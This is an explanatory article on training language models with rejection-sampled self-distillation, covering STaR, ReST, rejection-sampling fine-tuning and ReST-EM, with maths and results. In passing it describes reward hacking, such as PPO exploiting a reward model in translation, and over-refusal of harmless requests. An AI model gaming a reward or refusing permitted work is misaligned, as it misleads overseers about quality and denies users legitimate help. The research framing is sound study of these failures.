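# The limits of training a model for safety on its own filtered answers

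## What rejection-sampled self-distillation is

Rejection-sampled self-distillation trains a language model on a filtered set of its own answers. A developer samples many answers to each prompt, a judge picks out the acceptable ones, and the developer trains the model on them. No person or stronger model writes example answers. The method became well known as a way to improve reasoning, under names such as STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Researchers now also use it to teach models to refuse dangerous requests and to behave safely in other ways. It is cheap and simple, but the model trains only on answers it could already have written, so it is unclear how much safety it can gain that way.

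### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying those probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so for a prompt $x$ the model defines a probability distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over all possible answers $y$. Sampling means drawing an answer from that distribution, one token at a time. Two answers sampled for the same prompt usually differ, and a setting called temperature controls by how much. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

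Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on given example answers. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make each example more probable after its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, something scores it, and the update makes that answer more or less probable depending on the score. Rejection-sampled self-distillation also uses the model's own answers, but the update is ordinary SFT on the answers the judge accepts.

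The judge is whatever determines which answers are kept. For mathematics it can be an answer key. STaR, for example, keeps a written chain of reasoning only if it ends in the correct answer, according to the summary in *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024). For code the judge can be a set of unit tests. Safety has no answer key, so developers use a classifier that flags harmful text, another language model with written instructions, or a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a score. These judges sometimes keep a bad answer, which is called a false accept, or throw away a good one, which is called a false reject. A judge that consistently accepts some kind of bad answer has a blind spot. Error rates can be large. In *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the reward model trained for experiments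 on helpful and harmless answers agreed with people's choices on about 75% of validation examples, where guessing would get 50%.

The pass rate of a prompt is the share of the model's sampled answers that the judge accepts. If a model answers a dangerous request 64 times and the judge accepts four, the pass rate is about 6%. A related measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. It can be high even when pass rates are low. A prompt with a pass rate of 5% will yield at least one accepted answer in 64 independent answers about 96% of the time. Researchers use pass@k to estimate coverage, or how much probability the model already gives to good answers.

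### The procedure

One round runs as follows.

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample $N$ answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have the judge accept, reject or score every answer.
4. Keep some or all of the accepted answers and discard the rest.
5. Fine-tune the model on the kept prompt–answer pairs with SFT.
6. Stop, or go back to step 2 with the newly trained model.

Rejection sampling is a statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. One draws from an easier distribution and discards the draws that fail a test, so that the rest follow the target distribution. For example, to pick random points inside a circle, one can pick random points in the square around it and discard those outside the circle. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares the current model to the easier distribution,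 high-quality answers to the target, and a reward model to the test. Distillation usually means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, and in self-distillation one model fills both roles.

Lambert also says the method has no standard implementation, although many well-known training pipelines include it. Developers therefore have to make several choices themselves, and these matter more than one might expect from such a short recipe.

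How many answers to sample depends on how rare the good ones are. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, drew 64 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to each of 5,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role play. Only 2,388 of the prompts were usable. For 2,607 prompts no answer was harmful, so there was no failure to correct, and for the other five every answer was harmful, so there was nothing safe to train on. For harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, they drew only four answers each, because the model refused only 17.5% of the time. If that rate had applied equally to every prompt, all four answers would have been refusals for about one prompt in a thousand. But about 9% of the prompts dropped out, which means the refusals were concentrated on particular prompts, and an average pass rate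 doesn't show whether there are prompts on which the model almost never gives an acceptable answer.

Before sampling, a developer can also change what the model is likely to say. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They then trained the model on the accepted answers with the instruction removed, so that it would refuse without being told to. This method, called prompt-steered sampling or context distillation, raises the pass rate but may also change which acceptable answers turn up.

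The judge sets the standard the model learns. Lee and colleagues used one safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3. Gupta and colleagues took a majority vote of three classifiers to reduce the influence of any one classifier's quirks. Lambert suggests training a second copy of the model on answers picked at random from the same samples, which takes little extra work. If the copy trained on the judge's picks does no better than the random one, the judge or the samples are not providing a useful signal.

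Methods also differ in which answers they keep. Gupta and colleagues picked one accepted answer per prompt at random. Dong and colleagues kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, whatever its score. The difference matters for safety because, if all of a model's answers to a prompt are harmful, keeping the highest-scoring one still trains the model on a harmful answer. Another option is to keep the highest-scoring prompt-answer pairs across all prompts. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers each, choosing the top five pairs overall takes two answers to one prompt and none to another, so the training data tilt towards prompts on which the model already scores well. One safety protocol that Lee and colleagues tested for comparison tilts the data further by keeping a prompt only if all five sampled answers are safe. A prompt with a 50% pass rate passes that filter about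 3% of the time, so the filter removes nearly all the prompts where the model most needs correction.

The last two choices are which weights to start training from and how many rounds to run. In Lambert's version, the developer fine-tunes the checkpoint that produced the answers, and one round may be enough. Both safety experiments above sampled answers once from the unmodified model and trained on that fixed data set. Dong and colleagues instead repeated the cycle, training the latest model further each time, until its reward stopped changing. A developer can also restart from the original weights each round. The final model is then only one training run away from the original, but the earlier rounds still affect it, because the newest answers come from a model that those rounds altered.

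### Methods that are easy to confuse with it

In distillation from another model, a separate and usually larger model writes the training answers. SafeChain, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues compared with their own, trains much smaller models on safety examples from DeepSeek-R1, which has 685 billion parameters. Those examples can contain facts, arguments and habits that the smaller model would never have produced. In self-distillation, the model being trained writes all the answers, though an outside model may still judge which ones to keep.

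Best-of-N means sampling $N$ answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Used only at answer time, it improves what the user sees but does not change the model, so every new question requires another $N$ samples and another round of judging. Dong and colleagues describe their method as training a model to imitate its best-of-N output, which moves the sampling and judging from each use of the model into training.

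The newest source of confusion is a family of methods called on-policy self-distillation. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) — *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026)

 set out the basic version for reasoning problems. One model plays two parts: as the student it sees only the problem, and as the teacher it also sees the reference solution. The student writes an answer, and the training compares the two sets of next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, moving the student's towards the teacher's. The teacher's advantage comes entirely from the extra text in front of it, as *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) points out, and not from greater size. No judge accepts or rejects whole answers, and even a poor answer produces a training signal at every token. Prompt-steered sampling uses extra context too, but it passes complete answers through a judge and trains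 only on those that survive.

### Why it appeals for safety training

The most obvious attraction of rejection-sampled self-distillation is that nobody has to write the refusals. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, was an early step in this direction. The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful, collected its answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful ones, and had the model criticise and rewrite those answers according to principles drawn from a list of 16. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, using 182,831 such prompts with four revisions each and no human labels for harmfulness. The method is related to rejection-sampled self-distillation, but it rewrote bad answers instead of having a judge discard them. In both cases, people still choose the prompts and write the principles, and the judge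 often depends on human labels.

A second attraction is that the training answers are in the model's own style. Safety training can damage other abilities, possibly because examples from other sources train the model to write and reason in an unfamiliar way. Lee and colleagues measured this unfamiliarity with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model would be choosing among at each step. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the perplexity of its own accepted answers was 1.55, against 7.35 for STAR-1, a safety data set written with a larger teacher. Text that a model generated itself is expected to have low perplexity, so the effect on ability is better evidence. When they trained the same Qwen3 model on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of similar size, its average reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points, compared with about half a point when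 they used its own answers. Training on an outside teacher's answers does not always reduce ability. SafeChain's examples raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's reasoning average from 76.1% to 78.7%, slightly above the 78.4% it reached with its own answers.

The method also needs little memory and time. Sampling, judging and training are separate jobs, so a developer can load one model at a time, whereas PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, needs four models in memory at once by Dong and colleagues' count. On the smallest Qwen3 model, Lee and colleagues ran the method in about 3 hours, including data generation. GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, took 21.3 hours, and on-policy self-distillation took 37.2. On-policy self-distillation matched the 3-hour run on safety and scored nearly two points higher on reasoning.

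People can read the kept answers before training the model on them. Dong and colleagues present this as a defence against reward hacking, which means satisfying a test or score without doing the task it was meant to measure. If a reward model scores flattery or stock phrases too highly, someone reading the kept answers may notice. Readers can also catch over-refusal, where a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. They can only catch faults that show in the text and that they think to look for.

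How much safer the method can make a model depends on which answers the model can generate, which of them pass the filter, what the model learns from training on those, and how repeating the process changes the model.

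## What one round does to the model's probabilities

If a developer could sample unlimited answers to one prompt and fit the model perfectly to the accepted ones, the outcome of a round would depend only on the model's original probabilities and the judge's decisions, and one could calculate it by hand. Real training falls short of this ideal, and understanding the ideal first makes it easier to see how.

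### The ideal result

Let $a(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge accepts answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and 0 if it rejects it. The pass rate is the total probability of the accepted answers:

$$Z(x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)$$

Filtering removes the rejected answers, and the probabilities of the rest have to add up to 1 again, so each of them grows by a factor of $1/Z$. The kept answers therefore follow the distribution

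$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, a(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

and this is the target that SFT pulls the model towards.

The usual measure of how far $q$ lies from $p$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, draw answers from $q$, work out how many times more probable each one is under $q$ than under $p$, and average the logarithms of those ratios. Identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. Here the ratio is $1/Z$ for every kept answer, so the average is simply

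$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \log \frac{1}{Z(x)} = -\log Z(x)$$

with natural logarithms, as everywhere below. A prompt with a pass rate of 85% needs a move of 0.163. A prompt on which the judge accepts 4 answers in 64 needs a move of 2.77.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, of all distributions that produce only accepted answers, $q$ is the closest to $p$ in KL divergence. For any such distribution $r$, $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q) + \log(1/Z)$. The last term does not depend on $r$, and $\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, q)$ is zero only when $r$ equals $q$. So an ideal round makes the smallest change that gets every answer accepted, and it does not change whatever the judge does not test.

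Under this formula, an answer with zero probability stays at zero, since multiplying zero by $1/Z$ gives zero. Language models give almost every token some small probability, but developers often cut off the unlikely ones while sampling. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The $p$ in the formula is then this trimmed distribution, and everything outside it has zero probability. Very rare answers are usually missed too, since one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has less than a 1% chance of appearing in 64 samples. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude more generally that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no version of the training algorithm can make progress. Huang, Block and colleagues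 (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, similarly note that models that judge themselves cannot create information they did not already have.

Accepted answers also keep their relative odds. A yes/no judge cannot favour a very good answer over a barely acceptable one, and an answer it accepts by mistake gains probability by the same factor as the other accepted answers.

A second round with the same judge changes nothing. Every answer from $q$ passes, so the new pass rate is 1 and the new target is $q$ again. If later rounds do help, either the first round fitted $q$ imperfectly, training on some prompts improved the answers to others, or the model now finds an acceptable answer to a prompt that yielded none before.

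### A worked example

Suppose a model has four possible answers to a dangerous request: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, partial compliance and full compliance. The judge accepts both refusals, so the pass rate is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. The last column is for a different judge, which ranks the explained refusal highest.

| Answer | Original probability | After a yes/no filter | After best-of-4 |
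|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.60 | 0.706 | 0.316 |
| Explained refusal | 0.25 | 0.294 | 0.684 |
| Partial compliance | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Full compliance | 0.05 | 0 | 0.000006 |

With the yes/no filter, the harmful answers disappear, and the KL divergence is 0.163. But the flat refusal is still 2.4 times as probable as the explained one, as it was at the start, so this round has not helped if the developer wanted the model to explain its refusals.

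Best-of-4 raises the probability of an explained refusal from 0.25 to $1 - 0.75^4 = 0.684$, because it returns one whenever at least one of the four samples is an explained refusal. The ranking judge can keep changing the model after the first round, and a second round of best-of-4 would raise this probability to 0.99. Best-of-4 does not eliminate harmful answers, because about once in 2,000 draws all four samples comply and it has to keep one of them.

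For years, researchers computed the distance that best-of-$N$ moves a model with the formula

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that this formula is only an upper bound. In the example above it gives 0.636, while the true KL divergence is 0.482. The gap can be much larger. In the paper's simplest case, a model has two equally likely answers and the judge prefers one of them. However large $N$ is, best-of-$N$ can at most return the preferred answer every time, which gives a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or 0.693. The formula keeps growing with $N$ and reaches 5.9 at $N = 1{,}000$.

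The formula is nearly right when each answer is so improbable that the $N$ samples are unlikely to include a repeat. This is a reasonable assumption for long essays or proofs, but a poor one for a model that answers most dangerous requests with the same stock sentence. Using the formula to report how far safety training has moved such a model may overstate the distance considerably.

### Fine-tuning as a reinforcement-learning step

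A policy-gradient method, the basic kind of reinforcement learning for language models, changes the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. If the reward is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the expected reward is the pass rate, and calculus gives

$$\nabla Z(x) = \sum_y a(x,y)\, \nabla p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[\, a(x,y)\, \nabla \log p(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

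where $\nabla$ denotes the direction of steepest increase and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the model's own answers. The term $\nabla \log p(y \mid x)$ is exactly the SFT update for answer $y$. One can therefore estimate the policy gradient by sampling answers, taking an SFT step on the accepted ones and ignoring the others. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, pointed this out when they introduced the method. They also listed the shortcuts that make STaR only an approximation: it takes the model's most probable token at each step instead of sampling, and it makes several updates on the same batch of answers. After the first of those updates, the answers come from a slightly outdated model.

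A reward of zero means that a rejected answer produces no update of its own. Its probability falls anyway, because the accepted answers gain and the total has to stay at 1. To see how much, suppose the model in the example stored one adjustable score for each answer and converted the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do for tokens. The average update to an answer's score would then be proportional to $p(y)\,(a(y) - Z)$:

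- flat refusal: +0.090
- explained refusal: +0.0375
- partial compliance: −0.085
- full compliance: −0.0425

With unlimited samples, pushing accepted answers up moves the model in the same direction as pushing rejected answers down. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is true in general. This no longer holds with only a few samples. Training on one accepted flat refusal raises its score and lowers each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's probability. The explained refusal has a probability of 0.25 and full compliance has 0.05, so the update lowers the explained refusal's score five times as much, even though the judge would have accepted that answer too.

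The average updates also favour the flat refusal over the explained one, which seems to contradict the claim that accepted answers keep their relative odds. If the training set is fixed, the imbalance is temporary, because SFT converges only at $q$, where the odds are back to 2.4 to 1. If the developer instead draws fresh samples after every small step, nothing restores the odds, and the flat refusal, being more common, keeps gaining until nearly every sample passes the filter.

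Training on a fixed set also has a weaker guarantee. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that SFT on filtered answers raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The bound equals the true pass rate at the start of training and drops below it as the model changes. A model that has reached $q$ has a pass rate of 1. The bound at that point is 0.988 in the four-answer example but only 0.24 for a prompt that starts with a pass rate of 4 in 64, so the guarantee is weakest on the prompts where the model most needs to change.

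### Fine-tuning as expectation-maximisation

Singh and colleagues derive the same procedure from expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here, the observed fact is that the judge accepted an answer, and the hidden part is which answer. The expectation step calculates how probable each answer is, given that the judge accepted it. That distribution is $q$, and sampling and filtering draws from it. The maximisation step adjusts the weights to make those answers as probable as possible, which is SFT.

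This reading gives a guarantee about repeated rounds. Write $p_\theta$ for the model with weights $\theta$, and $Z_\theta$ for its pass rate. For any distribution $r$ over accepted answers,

$$\log Z_\theta(x) \ge -\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Filtering sets $r$ to $q$, which makes the two sides equal for the current model. SFT then lowers $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, so the right-hand side rises and the pass rate must rise too. Over a set of prompts, the average of $\log Z$ cannot fall from one round to the next if the samples represent $q$ accurately and SFT finds the best fit. Neither condition holds exactly in practice, and the guarantee covers only the training prompts.

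### Where real training departs from the ideal

A real training set holds only a few answers per prompt. In the four-answer example, four samples would miss the explained refusal about 32% of the time, and the model would then train only on flat refusals for that prompt. Longer answers make this worse because each sample is one of an enormous number of acceptable strings. Training repeatedly on the same few strings can teach the model those strings instead of the distribution they came from. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but accuracy on new coding problems fell in the second round, probably because the model had overfitted to a small problem set. Decugis and colleagues found that reinforcing successes much more strongly than failures narrows the model's output, since successful answers resemble each other more than failed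 ones do.

Even with enough samples, SFT may not remove all the harmful answers. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, point out that SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, which heavily penalises a model for failing to produce something that $q$ produces. Leftover probability on rejected answers adds very little to this divergence. A model that matched $q$ except for complying 2% of the time would have a KL divergence of only 0.02 from the target. The reverse measure, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, would be infinite, because the model sometimes gives answers that $q$ never gives. Kruszewski and colleagues worked on mathematical proofs, where a failed attempt does little harm, and they warn that looser adherence to the judge could be more worrying when the aim is to align a model's behaviour.

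#### Easy and hard prompts

The ideal treats each prompt separately, but a training set mixes them, so how the developer weights the accepted answers determines which prompts affect the model most. For example, if the developer samples 64 answers to each of two prompts with pass rates of 90% and 5%, the judge accepts about 58 answers to the easier prompt and 3 to the harder one. If the developer trains on all of them, the easier prompt supplies about 18 times as many examples, although it needs far less correction.

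Training on every accepted answer corresponds to raising the average pass rate. Davis and Recht show that training on the same number of accepted answers per prompt corresponds approximately to raising the average logarithm of the pass rate, which puts much more weight on hard prompts. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 5% to 10% adds as much to the average pass rate as raising it from 90% to 95%, but about 13 times as much to the average logarithm.

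Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm, and note that a flexible enough model, trained to the optimum, would reach a pass rate of 1 on every prompt either way. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for the logarithm on the grounds that ordinary supervised learning already maximises a log-probability, and reports better results than standard reinforcement learning on every model and task it covers. There is also a practical case for the logarithm in safety training, because the prompts with low pass rates are the jailbreaks that usually work, and no real training run reaches the optimum on all of them.

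Training on the same number of accepted answers per prompt still leaves out prompts that have none. A prompt with a pass rate of 1% has only a 47% chance of yielding at least one accepted answer in 64 samples, so on average it gets about half its intended weight. *SERA* (2026) derives nearly the same reduction for a reinforcement-learning version, $1 - (1-Z)^{N-1}$, and proposes giving harder prompts more of the total sampling budget.

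Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, found a severe imbalance between easy and hard problems in an existing mathematics data set whose answers came from GPT-3.5. Filtering had left no answers for 51.1% of the problems in the hardest category, which supplied only 10.5% of all answers. To address this, they either sampled each problem until it had 40 correct answers or reached a limit, or aimed for more correct answers on harder problems, up to 192. Singh and colleagues used less compute, sampling 32 solutions per mathematics problem and keeping at most 10 correct ones. This cap stops easy problems from dominating but doesn't help with problems for which no sampled solution is correct.

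#### Effects on other prompts

The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its answers to others, including prompts the developer never sampled. Safety training depends on this, because nobody can sample every jailbreak in advance. Over-refusal can spread the same way. The formula for $q$ covers one prompt at a time, so it can't predict either effect.

Some evidence suggests that a model forgets less about other tasks when fine-tuning keeps it close to the original. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different distributions over labels were perfectly accurate. They calculated which of these was closest to the original network in KL divergence and trained on labels drawn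 from it. The resulting network forgot less about clothing than networks trained by reinforcement learning or on arbitrary correct labels. In this setting, KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the direction used here and 0.96 in the opposite direction. For language models, the $R^2$ was 0.71 in the opposite direction.

That result concerns abilities the network already had. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, measured how much one round improves answers to new prompts. The task was to apply a short list of operations to a range of integers and report a single number. Chaudhry had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer each of 100 training problems 192 times, then fine-tuned it on the correct answers. Only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept came from the 34 hardest problems.

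On new problems from the same generator, the accuracy of sampled answers rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, depending on which problems the model had trained on. When the model always chose its most probable next token, accuracy barely moved, from 67.3% to between 65.9% and 69.6%. This is probably because, in the ideal case, filtering never changes the order of the accepted answers, so if the most probable answer was already acceptable, it stays the most probable. Only prompts whose most probable answer is bad can improve, and those supply few examples. On the hardest test problems, accuracy was 29.0% before training and between 23.3% and 29.7% after it. Some of the improvement in sampled answers may not reflect better reasoning, since a separate run that rewarded the model only for finishing with a clearly stated answer raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%.

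Chaudhry also tried three rounds on the 73 training problems that the model solved sometimes but not always. When the model always picked the most probable token, its accuracy reached 70.1%, compared with 66.9% after one round on the same problems. If the first round had been perfect, the other two would have added nothing on those problems. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of a better fit from that of improvements spreading between problems. It also covers only one artificial task and one small model, so the gain may be a different size for refusals.

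## What STaR, ReST and rejection-sampling fine-tuning achieved

Chaudhry's single round barely changed the model's most probable answers. The experiments that popularized the method in 2022 and 2023 showed clearer gains, mostly with weaker models and on tasks where answers could be checked with an answer key or unit tests. ReST used a reward model instead, so it is the closest of these experiments to safety training.

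### STaR

In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman and colleagues prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with a few worked examples. The model wrote a chain of reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the chains that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and had the new model try all the questions again. They repeated this until accuracy stopped rising.

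STaR's loop eventually stalls because a question that the model always gets wrong never enters the training set. STaR therefore adds a step called rationalisation, which puts the correct answer to each failed question in the prompt and asks the model for reasoning that leads to it. If the model then reaches that answer, STaR adds the reasoning to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the question unaided. This resembles prompt-steered sampling, but here the hint contains exactly what the judge checks, so passing the filter is weaker evidence that the reasoning is sound. When Singh and colleagues tried rationalisation in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

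The simplest test was adding two numbers of up to five digits, with the working written out column by column. GPT-J began with accuracy below 1% on two-digit sums and close to zero on longer ones. After 16 rounds of STaR it scored 89.5% overall, compared with 76.3% for a GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums to give the answer directly. Rationalisation mainly made learning faster. Without it, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered those one digit shorter. With it, the model learned several lengths at once, and its accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 32% after one round. In a further run with longer sums, it also solved many nine- and ten-digit problems, although the training set contained none.

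So repeated rounds can improve a model well beyond what its first samples contained, at least when the problems increase gradually in difficulty and success at one level helps with the next.

CommonsenseQA is a set of five-option multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning on the correct answers alone. STaR raised this to 68.8% without rationalisation and 72.5% with it, almost matching the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. Rationalisation helped much less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where accuracy was 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it. It produced reasoning for only an extra 0.5% of the training questions, so it added little training data.

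An answer key checks the reasoning only indirectly, but some evidence suggests that STaR improved it anyway. Twenty crowdworkers compared explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and they were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. But Zelikman and colleagues also found correct answers with circular explanations, which asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked for. A random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time, so many answers with bad reasoning pass the filter. The researchers warn that the problem is worse for yes/no decisions, and they had no solution for it. Sampling at higher temperatures also made it worse, by producing more correct answers from bad reasoning.

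Their other main limitation is that the model has to perform above chance from the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin to improve this way even on addition.

### ReST

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, applied a similar loop to machine translation. In a Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them. In an Improve step, they fine-tune the model on the translations that score above a threshold. The pool also includes the original human translations, to keep the model from drifting too far.

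Because sampling takes a lot of compute, ReST runs several Improve steps on each batch of samples and raises the score threshold for keeping a sample each time, for example from 0.7 to 0.8 and then 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an unchanged yes/no judge, an ideal second round would do nothing, but a higher threshold acts as a stricter judge, so the model has more to learn. Each increase also leaves fewer examples to train on.

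On German-to-English translation, the average reward-model scores were as follows.

| Training | Average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO, with about as much data as one Grow step | 71.6 |

The PPO model also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation, while ReST's BLEU score did not change. This suggests that PPO exploited the reward model and that ReST did so less, if at all.

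Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and every version of ReST they rated beat the model trained only on human translations. However, the versions with the highest reward-model scores did not get the highest human ratings. One Grow step gave the best human ratings, even though the reward kept rising with more. Gulcehre and colleagues think the reward model became less reliable as the translations moved away from those it had learned to score. They suggest collecting new human ratings between Grow steps and retraining the reward model on them, which would make the method more expensive.

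Some later work kept ReST's filter but no longer trained the model to imitate the answers that passed. *ReST-RL* (2025) samples new continuations from the selected partial answers and trains the model on these continuations with reinforcement learning.

### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), released in the same month as ReST, tested a single round of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K, then sampled 100 solutions to each of its 7,473 training problems. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or calculation and kept one of the rest for each distinct list of equations. They then added these to the human solutions and fine-tuned the original pretrained models on the combined set.

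| Model | Accuracy, human solutions only | Accuracy, own solutions added | Correct solutions per problem | Distinct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 35.9% | 41.7% | 53.3 | 5.25 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 41.6% | 47.5% | 60.8 | 5.19 |
| LLaMA 13B | 43.0% | 49.1% | 62.5 | 5.26 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 50.0% | 54.8% | 71.6 | 5.29 |
| LLaMA 33B | 54.6% | 54.5% | 88.7 | 2.78 |

The 33B model produced the most correct solutions but did not improve when trained on them. Yuan and colleagues point to the last column to explain this, saying that the model had largely memorised the human solutions, so its samples mostly repeated them. For the smaller models too, only about one in ten correct solutions used a new list of equations, and training on all the correct solutions, including repeats, did no better overall than training on only the distinct ones.

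Drawing more samples from one model is an inefficient way to get variety. For the 7B LLaMA, going from 1 sample per problem to 100 raised the average number of distinct solutions per problem from 1.17 to 5.25. Pooling samples from the four smaller models raised it to 12.84. Training on this pool brought the 7B LLaMA to 49.3% accuracy, 13.4 points higher than training on human solutions alone. The 13B LLaMA 2 gained only 5.4 points from the same pool, and a 65B model gained nothing. Weaker models benefited most, but part of their gain came from imitating stronger models, which is no longer self-distillation.

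In safety training, refusals are often near-copies of each other. A judge may accept 60 refusals out of 64 answers to a prompt, but the training set may still contain only one or two different ways of refusing.

### ReST-EM

By the end of 2023, Singh and colleagues had simplified ReST into a method they call ReST-EM. It uses a yes/no judge, leaves out the human solutions, and restarts training from the original weights each round. They tested it on Google's PaLM 2 models, using competition mathematics problems from the MATH data set and introductory programming problems from the APPS data set.

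Accuracy on new MATH problems rose by 5.9 points for a small PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for the largest. On APPS the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. The largest model therefore gained slightly more, the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found. These problems were harder, and the first samples came from models that had not trained on human solutions to the same problems, so memorisation was probably less of an obstacle.

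Repeating the process helped only on MATH, where the largest model reached 41.0% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. Singh and colleagues also ran a single round with three times as many samples, to check whether the later rounds helped only by adding data. That run reached 40.3%, so samples from the improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one.

Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones. The comparison used one solution per problem, on the roughly 5,000 of 7,500 training problems for which the model had sampled at least one correct solution. But a smaller PaLM 2 model improved more from training on the largest model's solutions than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems, which outweighed the benefit of a familiar style.

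Training raised pass@K for every K tested, usually with the largest gain at K = 1. The model got better at answering correctly on the first try and did not lose the ability to find a correct answer in several tries. Later studies of reinforcement learning examine whether this holds for much larger K.

Still, Singh and colleagues say that training may not close the gap between pass@1 and pass@K. One sign is that the most common answer among 64 samples from the trained model was correct on 48.8% of MATH problems, about 7 points above its best single-answer score. The model could produce those extra correct answers, but three rounds of filtering and training had not made it give them reliably.

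### What happens without a judge

In theory, all these gains should come from the judge. If the judge accepts everything, the pass rate is 1 and the ideal target $q$ is the same as the original distribution $p$, so training should change nothing. ReST's German-to-English results roughly fit this. Training on unfiltered samples added 1 point, and filtering added almost 6 more.

The results for code have been very different. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned the model on those solutions without checking whether they worked. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs. On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 42.4% to 55.3%. Its score on the hard problems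 rose from 18.3% to 33.6%, and its overall pass@5 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. The other five models they tested improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

The gain is possible because the samples came from a trimmed version of $p$. Sampling for the 30B model used a temperature of 1.6 and kept only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, then only the smallest group of these holding 80% of the probability.

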